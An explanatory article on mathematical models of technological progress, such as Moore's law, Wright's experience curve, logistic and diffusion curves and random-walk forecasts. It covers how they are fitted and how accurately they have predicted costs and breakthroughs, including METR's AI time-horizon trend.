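# Mathematical models of progress and whether they can predict technological breakthroughs

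## What does it mean to predict progress with a mathematical model?

A mathematical model of technological progress, or growth model, is an equation that describes how a measured quantity changes with time, production or investment. The quantity might be the price of a solar panel, the number of transistors on a chip, or the length of tasks an AI system can complete. Forecasters fit the equation to past measurements and extend it into future years. The best-known example is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, usually given as every two years.

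People have forecast technology for more than a century, but it became a discipline only after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to identify technologies of military importance. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines the field as predicting "the invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" of something useful. These tasks differ greatly, and growth models deal mostly with performance and cost, and with timing when it depends on either. It is much less clear whether they can help predict invention.

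### From measurements to a forecast

Solar panels are a convenient example because their price record is long. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives a price of $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. After inflation, the price fell by a factor of roughly 2,330.

A forecaster starts by choosing what to measure. Solar module prices cover only the panel and leave out the rest of the installation, whose cost has fallen more slowly in recent years. A good forecast of module prices could then be a poor forecast of what solar electricity costs. OTexts' *The basic steps in a forecasting task*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes defining the problem as often the hardest part of forecasting.

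The next step is to choose a curve. The quantity might grow by a fixed amount each year, by a fixed percentage (exponential growth), or exponentially at first before leveling off at a ceiling (an S-curve). In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of 25 studies that extrapolated trends, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) note that success depends on picking a suitable curve. Every curve has free parameters, which are numbers in its equation that forecasters estimate from the data. An exponential has two, the starting level and the growth rate.

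Fitting means finding the values of those parameters that bring the curve closest to the data. A residual is the gap between a data point and the curve at the same date. The usual method, least squares, minimizes the sum of the squared residuals, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones.

The forecaster then extends the curve, which is called extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond estimate that solar prices have fallen by an average of about 10% a year since 1980. If that rate continues, the 2013 price of $0.82 will fall to about 14 cents in 2030. Using the average rate between 1956 and 2013, about 13% a year, gives 8 cents instead. Both forecasts assume an exponential decline and use the same price record, so the first is about 70% higher only because its slope was estimated from different years.

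This is one reason a forecast should state its error. Farmer and Lafond think a single-number forecast has limited value and is dangerous if planners take it too seriously when the uncertainty is large. Their own forecast for solar modules gives probabilities, such as a roughly 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances up the axis stand for equal ratios (1, 10, 100) rather than equal amounts (10, 20, 30). A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year climbs the same distance every year, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. Taking natural logarithms turns y = y₀e^(μt) into log y = log y₀ + μt, a line with slope μ. Charts of technological progress nearly always use a logarithmic scale, since on a chart of solar prices with an ordinary scale, everything after 1980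 would lie almost flat along the bottom edge.

Forecasters often describe the slope of that line by its doubling time, the time in which an exponentially growing quantity doubles. The conversion to a yearly growth factor is

yearly factor = 2^(365 / doubling time in days).

For example, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has published two estimates of how quickly the time horizon of AI systems doubles. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate (here 50%). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports a doubling time of 207 days for systems released from 2019 to 2025. That is 365/207, or 1.76, doublings a year, so the time horizon grows by a factor of 2 to the power 1.76, or about 3.4, each year. A later revision (METR, 2026) gives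 a doubling time of 89 days for systems released since 2024, which is 4.1 doublings a year, or a factor of about 17.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip (Moore's law) | 2 years | 1.4 times | 20 years |
| AI time horizon, systems from 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times | 5.7 years |
| AI time horizon, systems since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 3.6 years |
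| AI time horizon, systems since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 2.4 years |

The last column assumes that growth continues at the same rate. Doubling times are easy to misread because halving one squares the yearly growth factor. Shortening the doubling time from 207 days to 89 makes the yearly growth factor about five times as large, even though doublings come only a little more than twice as often.

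Logarithmic charts can also mislead because equal distances on the page need not be equally hard to cover. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps are tenfold and look identical on the chart.

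### How wrong might the forecast be?

The most common way to state error is a confidence interval. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that, if the model's assumptions hold, produces ranges containing the true value 95 times in 100. Kwa and colleagues give an interval of 166 to 240 days around their estimate of 207 days. They obtained it by recalculating the trend 10,000 times on random redraws of their tasks and test runs and measuring how much the result varied.

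Small uncertainties in a growth rate compound into large differences in a forecast. Over five years, a quantity that doubles every 240 days grows by a factor of about 195, while one that doubles every 166 days grows by a factor of about 2,000.

An interval also covers only the errors included in the calculation. METR's method treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in those times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong forum post, and the intervals around individual systems' horizons widened by 14%, though the doubling time barely changed. The intervals also leave out the possibility that growth will stop being exponential next year.

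Error ranges based on a curve's residuals, the gaps between the curve and past data, can be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which this happened. The curve lies close to the old points partly because the forecaster fitted it to them. The expected error also depends on whether deviations from the trend last. If each year's deviation is temporary, the price returns to the trend line and the error stays about the same size however far ahead one forecasts. Farmer and Lafond instead model the logarithm of the price as a random walk with drift, in which each year's value is the previous year's value plus the average change and a random shock. These shocks accumulate, so the forecast becomes less certain with every year ahead. On average, this model also gave more accurate forecasts for the technologies they studied, especially over short periods.

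According to the OTexts chapter, nobody can properly evaluate a model until the data for the forecast period have come in. Researchers can test a model sooner with a hindcast, in which they fit it to data up to some past date, forecast the later period, and compare the forecast with what happened. They have to hide the later data while making the forecast, because a curve fitted to the whole record has already used the data it is being tested on. Farmer and Lafond ran hindcasts for 53 technologies. Many of the price records had only 15 or 20 points, too few to show much about any single technology, so they pooled the errors from all of them.

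### A regularity is not yet a law

*What Can Be Forecast?*, a textbook chapter, contrasts the time of tomorrow's sunrise, which anyone can forecast very precisely, with currency exchange rates, which hardly anyone can forecast with any accuracy. Sunrise is easier to forecast because people understand its causes better and those causes leave less variation unexplained. Astronomers know why the sun rises when it does and what would have to change for their forecasts to fail.

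The doubling every two years described by Moore's law came from engineers and the companies that paid them; no principle of physics requires it. Costs also don't always fall as they have for solar panels. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, and the cost of nuclear electricity has generally risen by a factor of two or three since the first plants.

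The National Research Council warns that extrapolation becomes harder when the forces that shaped a trend change substantially, and a forecaster who has only the trend may not notice that they have changed. Farmer and Lafond found clear breaks in the trends they studied, but these were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts, and the error ranges they calculated already include the effect of these breaks. That seems a fair defence of using a trend without explaining it, at least for technologies like the ones they tested, but it doesn't help predict when a particular trend will end. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) calls for both careful comparison of how well the models predict and study of the causes behind the patterns.

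### Three senses of "breakthrough"

People use the word for at least three different events, and a forecast of each would need different contents.

A threshold crossing happens when a known trend reaches a level that matters. Solar modules fell below one dollar a watt after decades of decline averaging about 10% a year, without needing an exceptional drop in any single year. Forecasting a crossing requires a price series, a fitted curve with its error range, and the level of interest, and it gives a range of dates. For example, a price halves in about 6.6 years if it falls 10% a year, but in about five if it falls 13%. The level has to come from outside the curve, such as from the price of a rival product, which may be changing too. Farmer and Lafond therefore forecast both technologies with their uncertainties and calculate the probability that one will be cheaper than the other at a given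 date.

In a jump, a measured quantity rises far above its earlier trend in one step, and the standard example is the atomic bomb. Grace (2015) compares explosives by how many tree stumps the same weight could blow up. A weight that could blow up one stump in the year 800 could blow up a little over three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines*, a collection of research on the pace of technical change, puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate (Grace's older estimate was 6,000). The same research found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, so even in this case, whether there was a jump depends on the quantity measured.

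Anyone who had extended the curve for chemical explosives to 1945 would have forecast a slight improvement, not the jump that came with the atomic bomb. Forecasting that jump would have required information from outside the series, either the rate of jumps in comparable technologies, which gives a probability but no date, or knowledge of a mechanism. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* attributes the jump to the move from chemical to nuclear chain reactions, two sources of energy on very different scales with no others in between. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first detonation, and from then on a physicist had grounds to expect a jump.

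The remaining sense is a new invention, of a kind that nobody had measured before. The nuclear power station is an example. An economist in 1937 could consult many decades of coal prices but had no fission electricity costs to plot, because nobody knew of fission. The first commercial plant opened in 1956. It came from the same discovery as the bomb but brought no comparable drop in the cost of electricity. A forecast of a new invention has to describe it, give reasons for thinking it possible, and attach a date or a probability, all without data to fit. Forecasters have mostly turned to expert judgement. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, asked experts to list scientific breakthroughs they considered urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's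 answers, and may then revise their own. Growth models become usable once an invention exists and people start recording its price or performance.

### Forecasting a quantity and forecasting its consequences

Suppose a forecaster in 1995 had known exactly how dense computer chips would become. Doubling every two years gives a 64-fold increase by 2007, when Apple released the iPhone. That figure would have helped a chip designer, but the forecaster could not have used it to predict touchscreens, mobile data networks, app stores, or whether people would want to carry all this in a pocket. Smartphones needed denser chips, but the same chips could also have supported many products that nobody made.

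IEEE's *Technology forecasting*, an overview from the engineers' professional association, limits the field to specific technical parameters, as opposed to broad social or economic trends. Predicting the consequences of a change in a parameter requires a further claim about what people will do once it reaches a given level, and that claim needs its own evidence and error range. For AI, even the link between test scores and ordinary work is disputed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from benchmarks greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that AI systems can complete.

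## Which curves are used, and what would make progress follow them?

Forecasters apply growth models to two kinds of quantity. Performance and cost curves track measures such as components per chip or dollars per watt. Adoption curves track how many people use a technology, or its market share.

People often confuse adoption curves with performance curves because both can be S-shaped. Adoption has to level off because a product can't reach more than 100% of households, but performance can keep rising long after everyone owns the product, unless something limits it. Nearly every American household had a television by the 1980s, and picture resolution has increased many times over since. The S-curves of past products' adoption are therefore poor evidence that a technology's performance is about to level off.

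| Curve | Original subject | Main input | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (Moore's law) | Components per chip, 1965 | Time | No |
| Experience curve (Wright's law) | Cost of aircraft, 1936 | Cumulative production | No |
| Logistic | Human population, 1838 | Level reached and room left | Yes |
| Gompertz | Human mortality, 1825 | Time | Yes |
| Fisher-Pry | Market share of a new material or method, 1971 | Time | 100% of the market |
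| Bass | First purchases of household goods, 1969 | Number of earlier buyers | Number of eventual buyers |

### Exponential improvement with time

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, write the general form of Moore's law for costs as

cost = B·e^(−mt),

where t is time in years, B is the cost at the start and m is the rate of decline. Nothing in the equation depends on how much anyone spends or builds, so progress under it is inexorable.

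Moore's original argument, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), was about manufacturing costs. Adding components to a chip made each one cheaper, because they shared the same piece of silicon and the same package, but beyond some point so many chips came out faulty that the cost per component rose again. The number of components per chip that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965 and had roughly doubled every year. Moore expected it to reach 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975.

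Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959 into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, together about 640. Annual doubling implied a total factor of about 65,000, so a factor of roughly 100 remained. He credited this to cleverer circuits and devices, which wasted less of the chip's surface. Moore expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking, but there was little wasted space left to recover, perhaps another factor of four. He therefore forecast that doubling would slow to about every two years by the end of the decade, whereas extending the line on his chart would have given continued annual doubling.

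Chips may have improved almost exponentially for decades partly because companies aimed for that rate. The Computer History Museum's *Semiconductor History* describes Moore's prediction as a self-fulfilling prophecy that became one of the industry's driving principles. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) proposes a more general mechanism, in which inventors combine existing ideas from all of science and technology into new ones. The stock of ideas therefore grows exponentially, and engineers in each field draw on it.

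### Wright's experience curve

Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, reported in 1936 that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the number built doubled. The usual form of his law is

cost = a·X^(−w),

where X is cumulative production (every unit made so far), a is the cost of the first unit and w is the experience exponent. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.322, that factor is 0.8, so each doubling makes the product 20% cheaper. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64, the eighth about $51 and the thousandth about $11. The early savings come quickly and the later ones take ever more production, since going from 1,000 units to 2,000 saves the same 20% as going from one to two. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the curve is a straight line with slope −w.

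Wright's formula described the average cost of all units made so far, while later work mostly applies it to the cost of the latest unit. After many units, the two costs fall at the same percentage rate, but with w at 0.322 the average stays almost 50% higher than the cost of the latest unit. A forecaster therefore has to know which one a published figure refers to.

The learning rate is the percentage saved per doubling, 1 − 2^(−w). Planners still rely on it, even for products nobody sells yet. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies Wright's law to the magnets and lasers of future fusion plants, and treats the learning rate as a source of both savings and uncertainty.

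Estimating w requires a figure for everything made before the records begin. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) assumes that production had always grown at its later average rate. Earlier production then equals one year's output divided by the growth rate, or 3.3 years' worth at 30% growth and 50 years' worth at 2%. For a slow-growing product such as milk, w can therefore be high even when costs fall slowly. If production grows by 2% a year and the cost falls by 2% a year, w is about 1, which means that costs halve with every doubling of experience, but each doubling takes 35 years.

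The common explanation for Wright's law is learning by doing, in which workers and managers find better methods with experience. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright deliberately avoided calling his result a learning curve and offered three explanations for it. One rival account, which Nagy and colleagues attribute to Goddard, replaces cumulative production with annual production. In this account, costs fall because larger factories are cheaper to run per unit, regardless of learning.

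### Why Moore's law and Wright's law look alike

Moore's law has costs falling with time and Wright's law has them falling with production, so it ought to be easy to tell which is right. Devendra Sahal showed why it usually isn't. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, as X = A·e^(gt). Every date then corresponds to one level of production, and replacing t with X in Moore's equation gives Wright's equation with

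w = m/g.

If a product has w = 0.322 and its production grows 30% a year, its cumulative production eventually grows 30% a year too. Each year's cost is then 1.3^(−0.322), or 0.92, times the previous year's. Wright's law therefore gives a steady fall of about 8% a year, the same rate as fitting Moore's law to those costs would give.

Nagy and colleagues checked this on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and transistors. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially for almost all of them, and the measured w was close to m/g. This is also why the two laws made about equally accurate hindcasts. The agreement follows from algebra when both trends are nearly exponential, so it can't show that production made anything cheaper.

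The laws predict different cost reductions when production growth changes. If production of the same product levels off after many years of 30% growth, Moore's law still predicts a cost reduction of 8% a year. Wright's law predicts 6.5% in the first flat year and only 2.3% in the tenth, because each year's output adds proportionally less to cumulative production.

### Curves with a ceiling

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed the logistic curve in 1838 to describe populations that run short of room or resources. He assumed that growth is proportional both to the level already reached and to the share of room left:

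dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K).

Here y is the level, K is the ceiling and r is the percentage growth rate when y is very small. To solve the equation, put everything containing y on one side, which gives

dy/y + dy/(K − y) = r·dt.

Integrating both sides gives log(y/(K − y)) = r(t − t₀), and rearranging this gives

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))).

The curve's three parameters are the ceiling K, the rate r and the date t₀ at which y reaches half the ceiling. That date is also the inflection point, because the product y(K − y) is largest when its two factors are equal. The percentage growth rate is proportional to the remaining distance to the ceiling. It is 99% of r when y is at 1% of the ceiling, 90% of r at 10%, and half of r at the halfway point. Early logistic growth is therefore almost indistinguishable from exponential growth.

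Both of Verhulst's factors make sense for a population but are harder to justify for a machine's performance. A physical limit is a good reason to expect a ceiling. For example, a solar cell cannot convert more than 100% of the sunlight that reaches it. But a limit does not explain why progress would slow down at the same pace at which it sped up, as the logistic curve requires.

The Gompertz curve drops that symmetry. Benjamin Gompertz, a British actuary, found in 1825 that adults' risk of dying rises exponentially with age, and later researchers turned his mathematics into a growth curve:

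y = K·e^(−b·e^(−ct)).

The ceiling is again K, while b sets the starting level and c sets how quickly growth slows. On a Gompertz curve, the percentage growth rate shrinks by the same proportion every year from the beginning. Absolute growth peaks at the inflection point, at about 37% of the ceiling, and the curve then approaches the ceiling slowly. If a forecaster believes that absolute growth has just peaked, the ceiling is twice the present level on a logistic curve and about 2.7 times the present level on a Gompertz curve.

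### How new products spread

John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric applied the logistic curve to market shares in 1971. Their model describes one way of meeting a need replacing another, as synthetic rubber replaced natural rubber. If f is the newcomer's share of the market, then

f/(1 − f) = e^(r(t − t₀)).

The ratio of the new technology's market share to the old one's grows exponentially, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The ceiling is assumed to be 100%, which leaves only two parameters to estimate. If r is 0.44 a year, the new technology takes about five and a half years to go from 1% of the market to 10%, and another ten to reach 90%.

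Fisher and Pry assumed that once a new technology has replaced a few percent of the old one's use, it will go on to replace the rest, because it is already competitive and has more room to improve than the old one. Their model does not allow for a third technology displacing the new one before the substitution is complete.

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published his model of first purchases of household goods in 1969:

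dN/dt = (p + q·N/M)·(M − N).

N is the number of people who have bought the product and M is the number who eventually will. Each year a fraction p of the remaining people buy for reasons unrelated to earlier buyers, such as advertising. Others buy because earlier buyers did, and their fraction is q times the share of eventual buyers who already own the product. If p is zero, the equation is Verhulst's. The logistic curve cannot start from zero because there is nobody to imitate, and adding p allows it to.

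Suppose M is one million, p is 0.03 and q is 0.38. Sales start at 30,000 a year and peak at about 110,000 a year after a little over six years, when 46% of the eventual buyers have bought. Sales then decline, even if the product is better and cheaper than before.

Adoption can influence costs. Once most households own a product, manufacturers sell mainly replacements, and cumulative production grows more slowly. Under Wright's law, the cost then falls more slowly too, so a chart of it may flatten even though the technology is not near any physical limit.

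### Progress as random search

None of these equations explains why costs should follow a power law like Wright's, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. John Muth offered an explanation in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986), which treats improvement as a random search through a fixed pool of possible methods, in which people keep whatever turns out cheaper.

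McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, use a simple model to show why improvement slows as cost falls. Cost runs from 0 to 1, and each attempt produces a new method whose cost is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range. If the present method costs c, the chance that a new one is cheaper is also c, and a cheaper one saves c/2 on average. The expected saving per attempt is therefore c²/2, which shrinks as cost falls because successes become rarer and each one saves less. At a cost of 0.5 the expected saving is 0.125, but at 0.05 it is only 0.00125.

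The exact average cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t), which is 0.1 after 9 attempts and 0.01 after 99. Halving the cost takes about twice as many attempts, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. Real products improve more slowly, so McNerney and colleagues assume that good methods are scarcer, with the chance of beating a low cost c proportional to c^γ. The exponent is then 1/γ. With γ = 3, the cost falls by roughly the familiar 20% per doubling, and each halving of the cost makes the next improvement eight times less likely.

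The theory concerns attempts, which nobody records. The same process leads to Wright's law if people make attempts in proportion to the units they produce. If the number of attempts instead grows by a fixed percentage each year, costs fall exponentially, as in Moore's law.

Muth's theory also allows for a slow start, irregular improvement and an eventual end to cost reduction. These features match factory records, but he set out to explain those records, so the match is fairly weak support. The end to cost reduction depends on the pool of possibilities staying fixed. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) had already presented a model in which basic research shifts the range of possibilities that applied researchers search. In the long run, progress in that model is only as fast as the advance of basic knowledge.

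### Why some technologies improve faster than others

In 2011, McNerney and colleagues extended the search to products with many parts. Changing one component of a machine usually affects others, so in their model a change to any component alters the costs of d components, including that component. An attempt consists of picking a component at random, drawing new costs for all d, and keeping the change only if their total cost falls.

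The more components a change affects, the less likely it is that the total falls, because a gain in one place tends to come with a loss somewhere else. The experience exponent works out as

w = 1/(γd).

With γ at 1, costs fall by 50% per doubling of attempts if each change affects only one component, 29% if it affects two, 21% if it affects three and 7% if it affects ten. The number of components does not affect the eventual rate. A product with thousands of independent components should therefore improve faster in the long run than one with twenty tightly linked components, although having more components prolongs the initial slow period.

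In real products, some components have more links than others. A component can improve when engineers redesign it or another component that affects it, and the easiest of these routes determines its pace. The component that is slowest to improve then holds back the whole product. In simulations with one such bottleneck, costs barely changed for long periods, then dropped sharply after a rare success. With several equally slow components, the drops came at different times, so the total cost fell smoothly. The model can therefore produce sudden improvements from ordinary trial and error, without any new scientific discovery.

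McNerney and colleagues had not tested the model on real technologies, but they suggested comparing improvement rates with design structure matrices, grids in which engineers record which parts affect one another. Basnet and Magee found too few of these grids to do that, so they used patents instead. They chose six words that tend to appear when an inventor describes one part of a design interfering with another, such as "prevent" and "undesirable", and counted them in the patents of 27 technologies whose performance had improved by 3% to 65% a year.

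Technologies with fewer of the words improved faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which accounts for about a third of the variation between technologies and is unlikely to have arisen by chance (p = 0.002). Word counts are a crude measure of how engineers' designs fit together, and a correlation across 27 cases can't rule out other causes. But engineering gives an independent reason to expect the result. Basnet and Magee cite Daniel Whitney's comparison of computer chips with high-power machines. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can isolate the parts from one another. In a high-power machine the parts have to match, and they produce side effects such as heat that engineers must manage elsewhere.

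Random-search models also leave out engineers' ability to learn from earlier attempts and to redesign a product so that fewer parts interact, as McNerney and colleagues acknowledge. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticizes the search models for ignoring the exchange between science and technology.

### Does production lower costs, or do lower costs raise production?

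Governments have subsidised production of new technologies in the hope of moving them along their experience curves. This works only if increasing production lowers costs. Falling costs could also increase production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, or progress elsewhere in the economy could cause both.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use a model by the economist William Nordhaus to show how misleading an experience curve can be. Suppose costs fall by 5% a year for reasons unrelated to production, while demand grows by 10% a year anyway and by a further 1% for every 1% drop in price. Production then grows by about 15% a year. Fitting Wright's law to these figures gives w = 5/15, a 20% cost reduction per doubling, although production has had no effect on costs.

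Adding a time trend to the equation usually fails to separate the two influences, because cumulative production tends to grow so smoothly that it is nearly a time trend itself. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) notes that when cumulative production is the curve's only input, gains from research and development are counted as gains from production.

Lafond and colleagues avoided much of this problem by studying American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what the battlefield required, largely regardless of price, and production rose steeply and then fell. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had fallen sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per vehicle kept falling more or less continuously, as expected if accumulated experience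 drives the improvement.

They assembled three sets of data and estimated the effects of experience and time together. The time trend represents all the improvements that would have happened regardless of how much the factory produced.

| Data | Series in the estimate | Cost reduction per doubling of experience | Share of the total cost reduction due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 14% | 33% |
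| Unit costs early and late in the war | 523 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by military branch | 7 | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and outside progress contributed roughly equally, and the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps that conclusion. Monthly output had a negligible effect once they had allowed for these two factors, which counts against Goddard's explanation, at least for wartime factories.

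The labour figures are the strongest evidence. When Lafond and colleagues left out the time trend, one version of their estimate gave a 20% reduction per doubling, the same as Wright's, and the effect of experience persisted across their checks. The contract prices are much weaker evidence, since the effect of experience disappeared when the estimate included a separate time trend for each branch. Government negotiators also used Wright's law to decide what to pay for aircraft, so some of those prices may follow the formula because people applied it.

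Experience in this study includes anything that grew along with production of a product, such as research on how to make it. Lafond and colleagues had no product-level figures for research spending. In other studies of wartime manufacturing, production explains less of the improvement. According to Lafond and colleagues' review, Thompson found that new machinery explained much of the gain in building Liberty cargo ships, and Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant stopped rising when production slowed.

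If half of a past cost reduction came from outside progress, a government that doubles production should expect a smaller saving than the raw experience curve implies. A forecaster who only wants next year's price can often ignore this distinction if production keeps growing as before. Products also differed widely in the wartime data, and experience had very little effect on the cost of some, so the average is a poor guide to any single product.

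## How accurate have these curves been on past technologies?

Hindcasts can show whether a curve predicts well even if nobody has settled why costs fall. Nagy and colleagues used them to compare six laws on their 62 technologies, each with a record of 10 to 39 consecutive years. They tested each law from every possible starting year and compared the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs, so forecasting twice the true cost counts as being as wrong as forecasting half of it.

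| Law | What determines cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best forecasts overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close to Wright, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worse at long horizons |
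| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and time | Excluded from the ranking after large, erratic errors |

Wright's law was slightly more accurate than the others, and the evidence that the errors of Moore's law grew faster with time was borderline statistically significant. Adding a second input didn't improve the forecasts. Nordhaus's formula fit the old data closely but predicted the later data poorly, which is usually a sign of overfitting. A curve with more free parameters can fit chance patterns in the data that don't recur.

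Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Beer, sodium and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

### What the error means for a ten-year forecast

Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error grows roughly linearly, by about 2.5% a year. This means that the root rises by 0.025 each year, or 0.25 over ten years, from its starting value, not that the error in the cost is 2.5%.

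If a forecast is wrong by 10% at the outset, it is typically too high or too low by a factor of about 1.6 after ten years and about three after 20. To get the ten-year figure, take the base-10 logarithm of 1.1, which is about 0.04 and has a square root of 0.2. After ten years that root has grown to 0.45, which squares to about 0.2, and 10^0.2 is about 1.6.

A forecast based on Moore's law and records ending in 2009 put the cost of electricity from household solar panels at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an error range of 3 to 12 cents. The forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. These ranges show the typical size of an error and are not confidence limits, so the true cost could easily fall outside them. Coal power cost about 5 cents at the plant, so the 2030 range for solar ran from less than a tenth of that cost to more than twice it.

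### Progress as a random walk

The solar forecast also began oddly. Expensive materials had recently pushed solar costs above their long-term trend, and because the forecast followed the trend line, it dropped sharply in its first year. Farmer and Lafond avoid this problem by starting from the latest price. If y is the logarithm of the price, their random walk with drift is

y(t+1) = y(t) + μ + n,

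where μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock with variance K². (Variance is the average squared deviation from the mean.)

After τ years, the logarithm of the price will be y(t) + μτ plus the sum of τ shocks. The forecaster doesn't know μ and has to estimate it as the average of the last m yearly changes, written μ̂. The forecast is therefore y(t) + μ̂τ, and subtracting it from the actual value gives

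error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of τ future shocks.

The variances of independent shocks add up, so the sum has a variance of τK². An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying a quantity by τ multiplies its variance by τ², so the error in the estimated drift contributes τ²K²/m. Past shocks affect μ̂ but are independent of future ones, so these two variances also add up:

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m).

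A ten-year forecast based on five past changes has a variance of 10 + 100/5 = 30, in units of K². With 50 past changes, the variance is 10 + 100/50 = 12. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it falls from about 5.5K to 3.5K, a reduction of a little over a third. No amount of past data can bring the variance below 10, because that part comes from future shocks.

The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon, τ, equals the number of past changes in the record, m. Errors come mostly from future shocks when the horizon is shorter than the record, and mostly from misjudging the rate of progress when it is longer. With five past changes and a 20-year horizon, the variance is 100 units, 80 of which come from error in the estimated rate.

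### How well the formula matched real errors

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They based each forecast on only six years of prices, or five yearly changes, to leave as many later years as possible for testing. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected, even after allowing for the uncertainty in estimating K from five changes. The paper's explanation is that good and bad years tend to come in runs. With the assumption that 63% of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change, the predicted errors matched the actual ones at nearly every horizon.

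However, they chose 63% because it produced this match, although the price records suggested about 25%. They therefore partly fitted the size of their error ranges to the same forecasts they used as a test. The way the errors grew is better evidence, because they adjusted only one number, and that number could easily have failed to fit 20 forecast horizons at once.

They also tried longer samples, up to 16 yearly changes, and the errors shrank about as much as the formula predicts. This suggests that rates of progress were fairly stable, since otherwise the older data would have been misleading. Beyond 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slower than forecast, but few records were long enough to test this properly.

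### From an error in price to an error in date

These results concern when a price crosses a threshold. The error in that date depends on both the error in the forecast price and how fast the price is falling. A price that is twice the forecast crosses the threshold about a year late if it normally halves every year, and about seven years late if it normally halves every seven years.

The ten-year errors below come from applying the formula, with the 63% carry-over, to Farmer and Lafond's estimates for five technologies. About two-thirds of outcomes should fall within the stated factor of the forecast, above or below it. The last column converts that factor into years of progress at the average rate.

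| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Forecast fall over ten years | Typical error in cost | Typical error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 150-fold | Factor of 3.2 | 2 years |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 36% | 90-fold | Factor of 6 | 4 years |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 4,400-fold | Factor of 115 | 6 years |
| Solar modules | 10% | 2.7-fold | Factor of 2.1 | 7 years |
| Primary aluminium | 2% | 1.2-fold | Factor of 1.5 | Nearly 20 years |

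Aluminium's price is the most predictable of the five, but the date it will reach a given level is the hardest to predict, because the price moves so slowly that a small error amounts to many years of progress. Volatility rises almost in proportion to the rate of improvement, but a forecaster can still predict when fast-improving technologies will reach a given price to within a few years.

Farmer and Lafond imagine a competitor that costs a third as much as solar modules did in 2013 and on average gets no cheaper. They expect solar to match the competitor's price after about 11 years, in 2024. If the competitor's price never changes, their formula gives solar about a 10% chance of being cheaper after five years, 50% after 11 and almost 80% after 20. A planner can use these probabilities, even though the likely crossing dates span more than a decade.

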